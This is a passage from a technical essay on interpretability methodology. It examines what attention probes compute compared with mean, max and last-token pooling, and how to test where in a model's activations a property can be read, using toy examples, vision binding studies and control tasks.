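The numerators of the first two lines add up to twice the numerator of the last, and the denominators do the same. So f(ab0) is an average of f(aa0) and f(bb0), weighted by their denominators, and must lie between them for any q and v. For example, let u be 3, 1 and 1 for a, b and 0, and let s be 2, −1 and 0. The outputs are 12/7 = 1.71 for aa0, −2/3 = −0.67 for bb0 and 5/5 = 1 for ab0. Weighting the first two outputs by their denominators, 7 and 3, gives (12 − 2)/10 = 1, the output for ab0.

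There is a general rule behind this. A head's output exceeds a threshold t exactly when

Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)(v·xⱼ − t) > 0

The head computes a number from each token separately and adds up these numbers. A mean-pooled linear probe does the same with a simpler number, θ·x − t. The head can multiply two features of the same token, which is why it solved the polarity problem, but both probes can combine information from different tokens only by adding.

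One head therefore cannot classify two positive and two negative texts correctly if the positive pair contains the same tokens as the negative pair, because the votes for each pair have the same total. For example, it cannot separate ab0 from aa0 and bb0, since two copies of ab0 contain the same tokens as aa0 and bb0 together. A position bias doesn't help separate ab0 and ba0 from aa0 and bb0, since the two pairs have the same tokens in the same positions.

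Two heads succeed. Let the activations be (1, 0) for a, (0, 1) for b and (0, 0) for the filler. One head has q = (4, 0) and v = (1, 0), and the other has q = (0, 4) and v = (0, 1).

| Text | Head for a | Head for b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa0 | 0.991 | 0 | 0.991 |
| bb0 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| ab0 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 1.929 |

A threshold of 1.5 separates the positive text from the others. Each head gives almost the same output for one matching token as for two, so its output indicates whether any token matches, not how many, and the sum passes 1.5 only if both heads find a match. Each head's output is a ratio N/D, so the condition N₁/D₁ + N₂/D₂ > t becomes N₁D₂ + N₂D₁ > tD₁D₂. Each of these terms multiplies two sums over the text, so it contains products of features from different tokens. The second head only doubles the number of weights, but it lets the probe combine facts that the model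 stores at separate positions.

Some other pooling rules can do this. In the MultiMax probe of Kramár and colleagues, each head contributes its highest value score. With the two value vectors above, these scores sum to 1 for the negative texts and 2 for the positive one. Taking the maximum of each coordinate separately, as Tyagi and Heimersheim do, also works here with a single linear probe. Ordinary max pooling fails because the highest token score in ab0 always equals the highest in aa0 or in bb0.

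### Counts and proportions

If a text is written out twice, the numerator and denominator of a head's output both double, so the output stays the same. Yu and Ha (2026), in *What Softmax Throws Away*, describe this as a blind spot of attention in general. The pooling step gives the same output for one complaint in 100 tokens as for three in 300. With real activations the equality is only approximate, because the second copy's activations differ from the first's. A position bias would also break it.

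Yu and Ha's remedy replaces the sum of the weights u in the denominator with (Σ uᵖ)^(1/p), where p > 1. Repeating a text r times then multiplies the output by r^(1 − 1/p), so at p = 1.1, doubling the text raises the output by 6.5 percent. They tested this in networks that predict new links in changing graphs, and predictions improved in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018), a study of how networks combine the features of neighbouring nodes, proves that max pooling can capture which distinct items a collection contains but not how often each occurs. The survey *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024) reports a result by Bueno and Hylton that, when collections can be any size, the only functions that max-pooled and mean-pooled networks can both approximate uniformly are constants. Intuitively, one token among enough others has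 almost no effect on an average, while a maximum doesn't depend on proportions.

An attention head with fixed q and v computes the average of u × s divided by the average of u. On long enough texts it therefore behaves like a mean, however sharp its weights looked on short training texts. A maximum is better for detecting whether something occurs at all in a text of any length. Mean pooling suits measuring how much of the text has some quality.

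### Comparing tokens with each other

A probe's query is the same for every text, so a head cannot weight a token by whether it matches another token. Suppose the label is "the text contains two numbers that add up to a multiple of ten". The texts "3 7" and "4 6" are positive, and "3 6" and "4 7" are negative. The two positive texts together contain the same numbers as the two negative texts, so one head must get at least one of the four wrong.

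Attention inside a transformer doesn't have this limit, because each token produces its own query, and the query from the 3 can match a 7. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) proved in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* that a single attention unit, with a network that processes each token before and after it, can mark every number that has such a partner. One layer can't do the same for triples unless its width or number of heads grows with the length of the text.

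Adding heads lets a probe compute more, but a probe with eight heads and 32-bit numbers still can't tell whether the two halves of a text of many thousands of binary tokens are identical, if each activation reflects only its own token and position. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, split a text between two people, Alice and Bob, and count the bits they must exchange to compute the output of a one-layer transformer. For each head, Alice and Bob exchange only their largest query scores and their shares of the numerator and denominator. For the eight-head probe, this takes roughly a thousand bits, a figure that hardly grows with the length of the text. But to decide whether the two halves of a text of N binary tokens are identical, they must exchange on the order of N bits.

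Two transformer layers can check whether the two halves of a sequence match, with a width that grows only as the logarithm of the length. In the first layer, each position in the second half attends to its counterpart in the first half and compares the two. The second layer averages the results, which shows whether any pair failed to match. An attention probe, or even a mean-pooled one, could do the averaging if the model had already made the comparisons.

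One head also fails when one token determines which other token matters. For example, a text might have two signs followed by a number, with the label being the sign at the position given by the number. The texts "+ − 1" and "− + 2" are positive, while "+ − 2" and "− + 1" are negative. Taken together, the two positive texts again have the same tokens in the same places as the two negative texts.

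This limits what probe users can take from a theorem about selection. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, studied inputs made up of T random vectors with d coordinates and a list of q positions. The task is to output the average of the vectors at those positions. They proved that a one-layer transformer with width on the order of d + q log T learns this by gradient descent. A fully connected network of any depth can't get below a certain error if its first layer has fewer than T × d neurons, because that layer loses some direction of the input and the target depends on every direction. In their simulation, with T = 200, d = 5 and q = 3, the transformer had a width of 175, while a fully connected network would need at least 1,000 neurons in its first layer to get below that error.

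The guaranteed error in that setting is only 0.0017, though, while the target's average squared length is 1.67, so the theorem rules out an exact solution by a fully connected network but not a good approximation. The theorem's transformer also builds a new query from each input's list of positions, which an attention probe can't do. In the pointer example, one head fails on the smallest case of the same task. The theorem is good evidence that attention gives language models an ability to select that other networks struggle to imitate, but an attention probe has only part of that ability.

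### Is choosing tokens a computation?

If computing means combining features that the model has not combined, then the head that multiplied relevance by polarity was computing. *ReLope* (2026) instead presents its attention probe as reading, under the heading "learn where to read". The probe predicts whether a model that handles text and images will answer correctly. *ReLope* calls the pooling lightweight because the single query adds only d parameters.

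That description fits some cases. A model may write its conclusion into one activation at an unpredictable position, and the head then only has to find it. But a high score doesn't show that this happened, and neither does a win over mean pooling. Suppose one activation in a 1,000-token text holds the finished answer with strength 1, and every activation carries independent noise of the same size. In the average, the answer has strength 0.001 and the noise about 0.03, so mean pooling fails even though the model has already computed the answer.

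Mean pooling also computes something new from the activations. If three tokens have polarities +1, +1 and −1, their average is positive, so a mean-pooled probe correctly indicates that most tokens are positive, even though no single activation encodes that fact. Computing across tokens is therefore not a reason in itself to distrust attention while trusting mean pooling. The difference is in how much each can compute. A mean-pooled linear probe adds up a linear score from each token. A single attention head can also multiply two features of the same token before adding, and several heads can multiply features of different tokens.

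Another reply is that researchers also select tokens by hand. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reads the last token in its main experiments. When it pools, it uses only the tokens that carry the concept, which are the answer for a truthfulness dataset and the whole review for sentiment, excluding special tokens. Max pooling did worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Mean pooling beat the last token for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, but the difference was not significant. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) applies last-token, mean and attention pooling inside a preset "detection mask", so even its attention probe chooses only among tokens that the researchers preselected.

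A rule like "take the last token" ignores the activations, so the probe stays linear. "Take only the answer" is a stronger rule, because the answer's position varies between texts. In the polarity example, the researcher who selects the tokens supplies r, which is part of the computation, and the probe only has to read p. Readers can see such a rule and judge how much information it supplies, which is harder with a learned query because it is a list of thousands of numbers. This advantage shrinks if researchers try several rules and report the best one, since they are then fitting the selection to the data themselves.

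### The argument from difficulty

Some researchers try to avoid the question of what counts as computing by arguing that hard problems take work, so if a weak probe extracts the solution from a model's activations, the model must have done nearly all the work. For example, if a linear probe could reliably tell from one activation whether White can force checkmate in five moves, it would be silly to credit the probe, because a weighted sum can't search through chess positions.

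The argument is sound when "weak" refers to the functions a probe can compute. The number of parameters is a poor guide to this, because a one-head attention probe on activations of 4,096 coordinates has 8,192 weights but carries out about eight million multiplications on a text of 1,000 tokens. The limits above are more useful. For example, if the label depends on matching arbitrary tokens and one head gets it right every time, the model must have done the matching.

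*An experiment on hidden cognition*, a blog post, tested the argument with a problem that its author designed to be too intricate for a probe. The author fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on messages that began with invented facts about the user. The model learned to slip a form of the word "surprise" into its answer when those facts satisfied a rule:

- For men, the rule held for employed users with a doctorate and for unemployed users who were married.
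- For women, it held for premium users with a secure connection and for other users whose age was not 45.

A linear probe then used one activation, at the start of the model's reply, to predict whether the rule held. Before any fine-tuning, its best accuracy was 74 percent. After the model had learned the behaviour, the probe reached 100 percent from layer 13 onwards. The author then trained the model to drop the behaviour, which vanished after about 200 examples. The probe still scored about 90 percent at that point, and it averaged 85 percent after 10,000 examples.

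The perfect score is strong evidence that the model combined the facts before the probe read them. For example, a 45-year-old woman with a premium account and a secure connection satisfies the rule, and so does a 30-year-old woman with neither. Two other women have the same ages but swapped accounts, and neither satisfies it. Each pair has the same facts overall, so no weighted sum of separate facts can classify all four women correctly, and neither can a single attention head that reads one fact per token.

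The lower scores are much less informative. Both classes were equally common in the data, but the frequencies in the post imply that guessing from gender alone gives 65 percent accuracy. A weighted sum that answers "no" for every man and uses the other facts only for women gets 79 percent, so a probe can reach 74 percent without evaluating the rule. The later score of 90 percent is higher, but a better weighted sum may exist. The author was unsure what the score meant and called the experiment mostly uninformative. The argument from difficulty needs near-perfect accuracy, or at least a clear idea of how accurate a probe could be without solving the problem.

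It also needs a problem that is hard for the probe, and people are poor judges of that. In a comment on the same post, the author describes asking a model for the median of seven numbers, sometimes adding a harmful purpose so that the model refused. Probes recovered the correct answer about equally well either way, which the author took as a sign that the model was still solving the problem. Finding a median normally takes sorting or comparing, but the example list is 23, 15, 33, 30, 25, 21 and 28, whose median and mean are both 25, so averaging would also give the right answer.

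Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale, with seven tasks that they present as hard. They compared probes and prompted language models with TF-IDF, a method that classifies a text by its word frequencies and uses no activations. On average, all the methods that did not prompt a language model, including TF-IDF, beat those that did, though the researchers caution that seven tasks are a small sample. Even when a task is hard for a capable language model, the choice of words can give a very simple classifier enough clues to do it.

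Even at its best, the argument shows that the model did most of the computation, but not that it did the last step. In the polarity example, the model had worked out which token mattered and what it meant, but left the probe to combine the two. The argument also doesn't show when the model did the computation. If the text is a worked solution that the model wrote earlier, it already contains the hard part, and a probe that can choose tokens may only need to find the line where the answer appears.

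## Readable at one position or readable from the whole sequence

An attention probe can predict a property equally well whether only one activation encodes it, every activation does, or none does and the probe computes it from several. Probing papers often describe all three cases by saying that the property is decodable from the model's activations. These are separate claims, and each needs its own probe.

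| Claim | Example | Probe that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated position:** the property is readable at one position named in advance | The last token's activation shows whether a review is positive | A linear probe on that position |
| **Every position:** one direction reads the property at all positions | Any token's activation shows that the text is French | One linear probe, trained and scored on all tokens |
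| **Moving position:** some position holds the property, it varies between texts, and the activations reveal which it is | One sentence somewhere in an email asks for a refund | A probe that picks one token and reads it linearly |
| **Combination:** no position holds the property, but several together determine it | Two prices, far apart, add up to more than the customer's budget | A probe on all the activations, after single-token probes have failed |

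A property that is readable at one position is also readable from the whole sequence, because a probe that receives every activation can ignore all but one. Other properties may be readable only from the whole sequence.

### One stated position

To test whether a property is readable at a stated position, researchers choose the position before they see any results and train a linear probe on the activations there. If the probe succeeds, the property is readable at that position and layer. If it fails, the property may still be readable at another position, or at the same one with a different kind of probe.

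Naming a position by its role is safer than naming it by its number. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that Llama models open the assistant's turn with several tokens and Gemma models with only a few, so the third token from the end is a different kind of token in each. A comparison of the two at "position −3" may therefore compare different kinds of token.

Researchers who study truthfulness usually read the final token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) justifies this by saying that causal attention ensures this position has gathered information from the whole input. Attention only makes that possible, though it often happens. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, each sentiment example was the first 120 words of a restaurant or shop review, so the last token was often just the word where the cut fell. A linear direction on that token's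 activation separated positive from negative reviews with an AUROC of 0.968 to 0.983 in three models. That word alone is weak evidence of the customer's opinion, so the activation must carry information from earlier in the review.

Activations can hold quite specific information about other tokens. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained small neural-network probes to name a word's neighbours from that word's activation alone, choosing among 8,282 words. With BERT, the probes named the next word correctly 62.3 percent of the time at the best layer, and the previous word 51.2 percent. Accuracy fell to 24.2 percent for words two places away and 14.7 percent for words three places away. Before BERT's first layer, where the words haven't yet mixed, accuracy was only 6 to 12 percent. (BERT reads in both directions. In a model that reads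 from left to right, an activation can reflect the next word only by predicting it.)

A probe that reads the activation at one word relies on the model to gather context, but the model may have gathered only which words are nearby. The probe could then label a word as a noun because the activation shows that "the" came before it, even if the model doesn't represent nouns at all. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis, and argue that neither the usual baselines nor restrictions on the probe can rule it out. If the hypothesis is right, it weakens a common argument for probing one word at a time, that such a probe can't combine facts about several words.

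The experiment shows that a probe can access the neighbours, but it doesn't show that probes rely on them. Accuracy also drops quickly with distance, so the hypothesis is more plausible for grammar than for the sentiment of a 120-word review. Either way, a probe's success at one position shows where information is, but not whether the model worked out the property or only stored clues to it.

### One direction at every position

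The every-position claim is stronger, and a probe trained at the last token doesn't test it properly. In a left-to-right model, an activation can't reflect a property that depends on later text. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", no activation before "Latvia" can reflect whether the sentence turns out to be true. The claim therefore has to specify the position from which the direction tracks the property.

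*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives an example in which probes fitted to the last token assigned confident truth labels to "the", "city" and "of". The paper also scored every token of each statement and took the class with the highest score anywhere. Averaged over 16 models and three datasets, the probes fitted to the last token did worse this way than when they scored only the last token. This test is harsh because one false alarm at an early token can change the label of the whole statement. Reporting accuracy at each position would show whether a probe works at most positions or only at the end.

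The poor results for max pooling in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* have a similar explanation. The researchers took the direction from last-token activations and then applied it to every token. As they say, the drop in performance shows that this direction doesn't transfer. A direction fitted to all positions might have done better, but they didn't fit one. Even if no shared direction worked, each position might still hold the property along its own direction, which a separate probe for each position would detect.

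### A position that changes from text to text

Suppose each text has ten tokens, and one activation at a random position holds a yes-or-no answer while the other nine contain nothing about it. A probe fixed at one position receives the answer in a tenth of the texts and is right half the time on the rest, so its accuracy is about 55 percent. All ten fixed-position probes do little better than chance, although every text has an activation from which a linear probe could read the answer.

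Separate probes work better if researchers can line up the positions by role. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) probed every layer of models such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, at tokens from the end of the question to the end of the generated answer. The signal for whether the answer was correct was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked again at the tokens that stated the exact answer. The position of those tokens varies between replies, so a probe that always read the tenth token would often miss them.

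Training a probe at every position and counting a text as correct if any probe is right would be wrong, because 20 probes guessing independently at random between two labels would all miss only about one text in a million. To claim that a property is readable at one position that varies between texts, it must be possible to find that position from the activations without using the label.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that probes should find the informative tokens themselves, since nobody knows their position in advance. Their method treats a statement as a bag of tokens, which is positive if it contains at least one positive token and negative otherwise. A first classifier scores the tokens, the highest-scoring ones in positive bags become positive examples, and a second linear classifier learns from these individual tokens. Unlike an attention probe, the method never averages activations.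 Its performance held when they scored whole statements, while that of the last-token probes dropped.

This is good evidence that a single activation can be enough, but weaker evidence that the activations show which position to read. During training, only tokens in the part that completes the statement, such as "Latvia", could count as positive, so the researchers had partly chosen the positions themselves. The statements were also short, and the decisive words came at or near the end.

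### Telling a moving position from a combination

An attention probe can succeed whether a property is readable at one position or only from the whole sequence. If one activation holds the property but its position varies between inputs, the query can put most of the weight on that position and the value vector can read the property there. If no single activation holds the property, the probe can spread its weight across positions and add up partial evidence. For example, if each activation holds one vote, +1 or −1, and the number of votes is odd, the sign of the equally weighted sum always gives the majority.

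The top-token test separates these two cases:

1. Train an attention probe on one set of texts, then freeze its query.
2. In each new text, keep only the activation with the largest weight.
3. Train a new linear probe on these single activations.
4. Compare its score on held-out texts with that of the full attention probe.

If one activation contains the answer and the query attends to it, a probe on that activation alone should score about as well as the full probe. In the voting example, a single vote agrees with the majority 75 percent of the time with three tokens and 54 percent of the time with 101, while the full probe is always right.

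If the probe has several heads, the test should keep one token in total. The two-head probe that detects a weapon and a target in the same message would pass if each head kept its own token, even though neither token alone shows that both are present.

Freezing an attention probe's query and training a new readout separates choosing tokens from reading their activations, because the new readout is an ordinary linear probe on activations the query has already selected. But the query was trained on the same kind of labels, so it may already favour tokens that separate the two classes. A stricter version takes the query from a probe trained on a different property, or selects tokens by a rule such as "the exact answer tokens". If the linear probe still succeeds, that can't be because the tokens were chosen to fit the labels.

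A property can fail this test even when each activation already holds it. Suppose nine activations each hold the same answer, +1 or −1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A linear probe on one activation is right 84 percent of the time, and a probe on the average is right 99.9 percent of the time. Averaging only removes noise from an answer the model has already worked out. One way to distinguish noisy copies from a property that exists only in combination is to use longer texts. In the voting example, single-token accuracy falls towards chance as the number of votes grows, but with noisy copies it stays at 84 percent.

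A passed test also needs careful interpretation if the property is the absence of something. Suppose the label is whether an email asks for a refund. If it does, the top token may come from the request itself, and one activation is enough. If it doesn't, the probe has scored every token, and the top token shows only that the strongest candidate was not a request. The probe can therefore score 100 percent on the test even if no activation in an email without a request represents "no refund requested". A probe at the last position would test whether the model has gathered this fact itself.

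Removing tokens and measuring the loss is a better test than inspecting the attention weights alone. EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* uses entropy to measure how evenly heads spread their weight, and reports that the spread depends heavily on the dataset and generally increases with the number of heads. Some heads attend to sensible words, such as gendered words in short biographies. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that softmax pooling often concentrated on a single token, and treats this as a fault. But a token with a small weight can still matter. With weight 0.01 and a value score of 100, it adds 1 to the output, more than a token with weight 0.9 and a value score of 1. Keeping only the top two, five or ten tokens also shows how many positions the probe needs. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) uses this kind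 of pooling, an average of the highest-scoring tokens, as a baseline beside attention pooling.

Another probe gives every position its own weights and adds up the scores. *COMiT* (2026) does this for a system that encodes an image as 256 tokens of six numbers each. One layer with 153,700 parameters maps all the numbers to 100 image categories. Averaging the tokens first cut accuracy to 6.42 percent in one run, so the position of each number mattered. This probe can combine information from fixed positions, but it favours systems that always store the same kind of information in the same place. A text model that stores the answer at different positions in different texts would score badly, even if some activation clearly encoded the answer each time.

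Sarfati and colleagues say that pooling recovers signal that no single position retains. An attention probe's score can't establish this without a fair test of what can be read from each position alone.

### Which colours go with which shapes

Two 2026 studies of vision models come close to making these comparisons. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and has an activation for each one, often with an extra token that summarises the whole image. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether such models keep track of which features belong to the same object. A model could detect red, blue, a square and a circle in an image without representing whether the square is red.

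Each image used six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, which allow 36 kinds of object, and showed 18 of those kinds at random places. Specifying which kinds are present in a test image takes 39.9 bits, of which 7.0 cover which colours and shapes appear and 32.9 cover how they are paired. For each kind, a probe on the frozen model, DINOv2-Large, predicted whether that kind was present, given the true answers for the kinds earlier in a fixed list. Subtracting the probes' total loss from 39.9 gives the number of bits recovered.

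| Activations | Probe | Bits recovered | Share of 39.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 | 14.3% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 | 44.9% |
| Summary token | Four-layer network | 19.4 | 48.5% |
| All patches | Attention with a quadratic readout | 36.8 | 92.2% |

The attention probe computed a separate query for each kind of object from the true answers for the earlier kinds. It then applied a quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of coordinates, to the weighted average of the patches.

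Most of the gap between the two probes was in identifying which colour went with which shape. The best probe on the summary token identified the colours and shapes in the image almost as well as the attention probe, leaving 1.3 of the 7.0 bits unexplained compared with 1.2, but it was much worse at pairing them.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary token encodes less than half of the binding information. Their figure of 48.5 percent is only a lower limit, since a probe's loss can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty. They take the limit as close to the true value because networks like the four-layer probe can in principle approximate any function, but training may not find the right one. It is safer to say that these probes, trained on 39,200 images, extracted less than half, which is a claim about V-information.

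The choice of probe also changes the answer for the summary token. The linear probe recovers only 0.3 bits about pairing once the information a quadratic probe extracts about colours and shapes is subtracted. Subtracting what a linear probe extracts about them instead would leave about 3 bits, under a tenth of the 32.9 bits. The quadratic probe recovers 12.5 bits. Most of the pairing information in the summary token is therefore available only when the probe multiplies features, so by the standard of a linear probe, the model hasn't finished computing the pairing.

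The attention probe's 92.2 percent could come from reading a single position that moves between inputs or from combining several positions. Huang and colleagues observe that when an object is present, the highest weight almost always falls on its patch. This favours a single moving position, but the observation is qualitative, and they don't score a probe that reads only the top patch. Such a score would still leave two doubts. Their readout multiplies features, so the patch might hold "red" and "square" separately, and the probe might combine them. And when an object is absent, no patch holds it, so the probe has to rule out every patch. A top-patch test with a linear readout would address the first doubt but not the second.

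Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, tested the two halves of the moving-position claim separately. Each image contained one target, a red, yellow or purple circle or upright triangle, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of the other objects shared the target's colour and others its shape, but none shared both. A linear classifier predicted the target's colour and shape from the activations of SigLIP, a frozen image model that splits each image into 729 patches. The classifier's input was the average over all patches, an average weighted by one learned query, or the average over only the patches at the target's known location.

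They also edited each image by swapping the target's colour or shape with another object's, so the overall counts of colours and shapes stayed the same. A probe scored only if it classified both versions correctly, which would happen 2.8 percent of the time by chance.

| What the linear classifier receives | Accuracy, target alone | Accuracy on both versions, with other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all patches | 99.8% | 2.8% |
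| Average weighted by a learned query | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Average of patches at the known location | 100.0% | 99.3% |

The known-location result shows that the patches around the target hold the answer in linear form. The learned query's result shows that the activations also reveal where the target is. Without the edited pairs, the plain average still got 40 to 63 percent of the cluttered images right, where chance is 17 percent, apparently from counts of colours and shapes over the whole scene. The edits made those counts useless.

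Even so, the query may have done part of the binding. If a patch stores colour and shape as separate features, the target matches the query on both and each decoy on only one. With a score of 4 for each match, the softmax gives the target about 55 (e⁴) times the weight of each decoy. The probe can then find the right pairing even if the model has only placed the two features in the same patch. The known location also covered several patches, so neither result shows that a single patch was enough.

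In photographs, the location was harder to recover from the activations. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked about the colours of two objects of the same kind in one photo, such as the animal above and the animal below, and counted a pair only if both answers were correct. Linear classifiers scored 1.8 percent on the average of all patches, 16.2 percent when a query computed from the question weighted the patches, and 31.5 percent when given the known location. In their main version, which used a small neural network as the classifier instead, the query put an average of 62 percent of its weight on one patch and spread the rest over a few others.

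### What a paper can claim after each result

Each of these tests applies to a single layer. A property that can be read only by combining several positions at layer 10 may be readable from the last token alone by layer 20, if the layers in between have moved the information there. Each claim therefore has to specify the layer, and a negative result at one layer doesn't rule out a positive result at the next.

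| Result | What the paper can claim |
|---|---|
| A linear probe at a position chosen in advance matches the attention probe | The property is readable at that position. If the text there or nearby states the clues, the probe may still be using those. |
| One direction works at each position after the text settles the property | The property is readable throughout, from that point on. |
| No fixed position matches the attention probe, but its top token, read linearly, does | Single activations hold the evidence, and a learned query finds them. If the label can mean "absent", the probe did the checking. |
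| The top token falls well short, and the full attention probe still succeeds | The property is readable from the sequence. The activations may hold noisy copies of it or only its ingredients. |
| Only a probe that multiplies features succeeds | The activations determine the property, and the probe may have done the last step. |
| Every probe fails | These probes did not extract the property from this layer with this much data. |

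## Controlled tests: false labels, untrained models and text-only baselines

To judge how much of a probe's score is due to the model, researchers can repeat the experiment with false labels, an untrained model, or the plain text instead of the activations, and see how much the score drops. Some of these controls need a new design for a probe that reads the whole text.

### Random labels that a probe can learn

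Hewitt and Liang tested probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo's first layer above the embeddings. They built a control task, of the kind Voita and Titov later used, by drawing a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and giving the word that tag wherever it appeared. For example, "dog" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, because the researchers made them up for the experiment. A probe can learn them by recognising each word from its activation and remembering its tag, which is the same in the training and test sentences. The best score it can expect is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus a few correct guesses on the rest.

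Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, much narrower | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not help, and selectivity for the one-layer probe fell to 4.1. Narrowing the hidden layer did help, and it barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

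The hidden-layer probe often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden-layer probe detected a plural ending and a proper noun as separate cues and combined them. If so, the error came from the probe computing the label itself rather than reading it from the activations.

A probe's accuracy on random tags depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) turns the probing question into a prompt for the language model. This method scored 74.48 percent on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that gap, called selectivity, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the representation can't help a probe learn random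 labels, since an activation that makes the word easy to identify does help. In the extreme case of one-hot vectors, a linear probe has a separate weight for every pairing of word and tag, so it can learn any random tags perfectly for the words it has seen.

Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers shows the same dependence. The linear probe scored 96.6 on real tags with ELMo's second layer, slightly worse than with the first, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relies less on word identity in the second layer. Researchers therefore have to rerun the control task for each layer and model they probe.

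### A probe that chooses a position

Their second task used a probe more like an attention probe. For each word, the probe predicted which word grammatically governs it. It received every activation in the sentence, scored each position against the current word, and applied a softmax to the scores. Unlike an attention probe, it used a new query for each word and output a position rather than a classification of the text.

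As a control, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules, which were to always point to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. The simplest probe, which multiplies the two activations through a single matrix, scored 89.0 on real grammar and 82.4 on the random rules, a difference (selectivity) of 6.6. (Their text gives 16.7 for this probe, but their table lists that figure for the version with dropout.) With one hidden layer, the probe scored higher on the random rules (93.0) than on real grammar (92.3).

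These selectivities can't be compared with those for parts of speech, because three rules are easier to memorise than 45 tags. Still, the simplest of these probes could learn arbitrary rules for choosing positions almost as well as it learned grammar, so a learned query does not necessarily find tokens the model has marked as important.

### Why shuffled labels are a weaker control

Many researchers use an easier control, keeping the texts but shuffling the real labels among them. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for probes tracking properties that change along a sequence, such as parity (whether a running total is odd or even). It moves each sequence's full list of labels to another sequence. Over ten shuffles and three versions of each model, the control probes averaged between 49.8 and 50.2 percent on parity, while the real probes scored at least 99.97 percent. The paper calls this a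 selectivity test, after Hewitt and Liang.

The control result was certain before anyone trained a probe, because each test sequence carries labels from an unrelated sequence and nothing in it predicts them. The best strategy for a probe of any size is to guess the most common label at each position, which gives 50 percent accuracy for parity. On Hewitt and Liang's random tags, by contrast, the linear probe scored 71 percent and the one-layer network scored 93 percent, so we know that their capacities differ.

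A probe's training accuracy on shuffled labels can reveal its capacity. A linear probe on activations of 4,096 coordinates can fit any yes-or-no labels for 4,000 texts perfectly, as long as the activations are linearly independent. If the labels were shuffled, it would still score 50 percent on new texts, so a paper that reports only that score leaves out the evidence of the probe's capacity.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, probe models that forecast quantities such as electricity use, where a token is a short stretch of measurements. Their control gives each token one of four labels at random, and the probe never got above 26.4 percent, where chance is 25. They acknowledge that this control stays at chance by construction and, unlike word-based control tasks, does not measure the probe's capacity. Subtracting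 the control accuracy to get "selectivity" changed almost nothing, since the average gain through the first layer was 26.71 points in raw accuracy and 26.70 in selectivity.

Another of their experiments shows how much a probe can compute without such a control detecting it. One property was volatility, which sorts stretches of 16 measurements into four groups by how much the values vary. On one dataset, a linear probe on the embeddings scored 38.9 percent and a small neural network scored 99.0 percent. The embeddings are only the raw measurements multiplied by a matrix, plus a position code. Kim and Kim explain that the neural network can recover the measurements and apply the formula for variance itself. Random labels would have left this network at chance as well, even though it, not the model, computed the volatility.

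Shuffling the labels is still a useful check on the experiment. If a probe beats chance on shuffled labels, information has leaked from training to test, perhaps because tokens from one text ended up in both sets. Shuffling also shows what score to expect by chance when some labels are more common than others.

### What a control task for an attention probe would need

Whole texts rarely recur the way words do, so the random label has to depend on something inside the text that recurs. This could be a word, or the question if the dataset has many answers to each question, with some in training and others in the test set.

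Researchers could assign a random sign, + or −, to each word in a list of common words. Every text would contain three listed words, one of them right after a colon, and the text's label would be the sign of that word. An attention probe's head can give the word after the colon a high weight, if the activation there shows what came before it, and read off the sign the probe memorised in training. A mean-pooled linear probe can only add up the three signs, so it predicts the majority sign, which matches the label 75 percent of the time. The gap between 75 percent and the attention probe's score would measure how much the probe gains by choosing tokens, on labels the language model could not have learned.

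The result would still need careful interpretation, because a linear probe at the last position could also learn the signs if the model's own attention had copied the word after the colon there. The control therefore has to run on the actual activations, and comparing several probes on it would show which part of the task the model had made easy.

No one appears to have run a control task of this kind on an attention probe. Doing so would take little effort, because it needs new labels but no new model.

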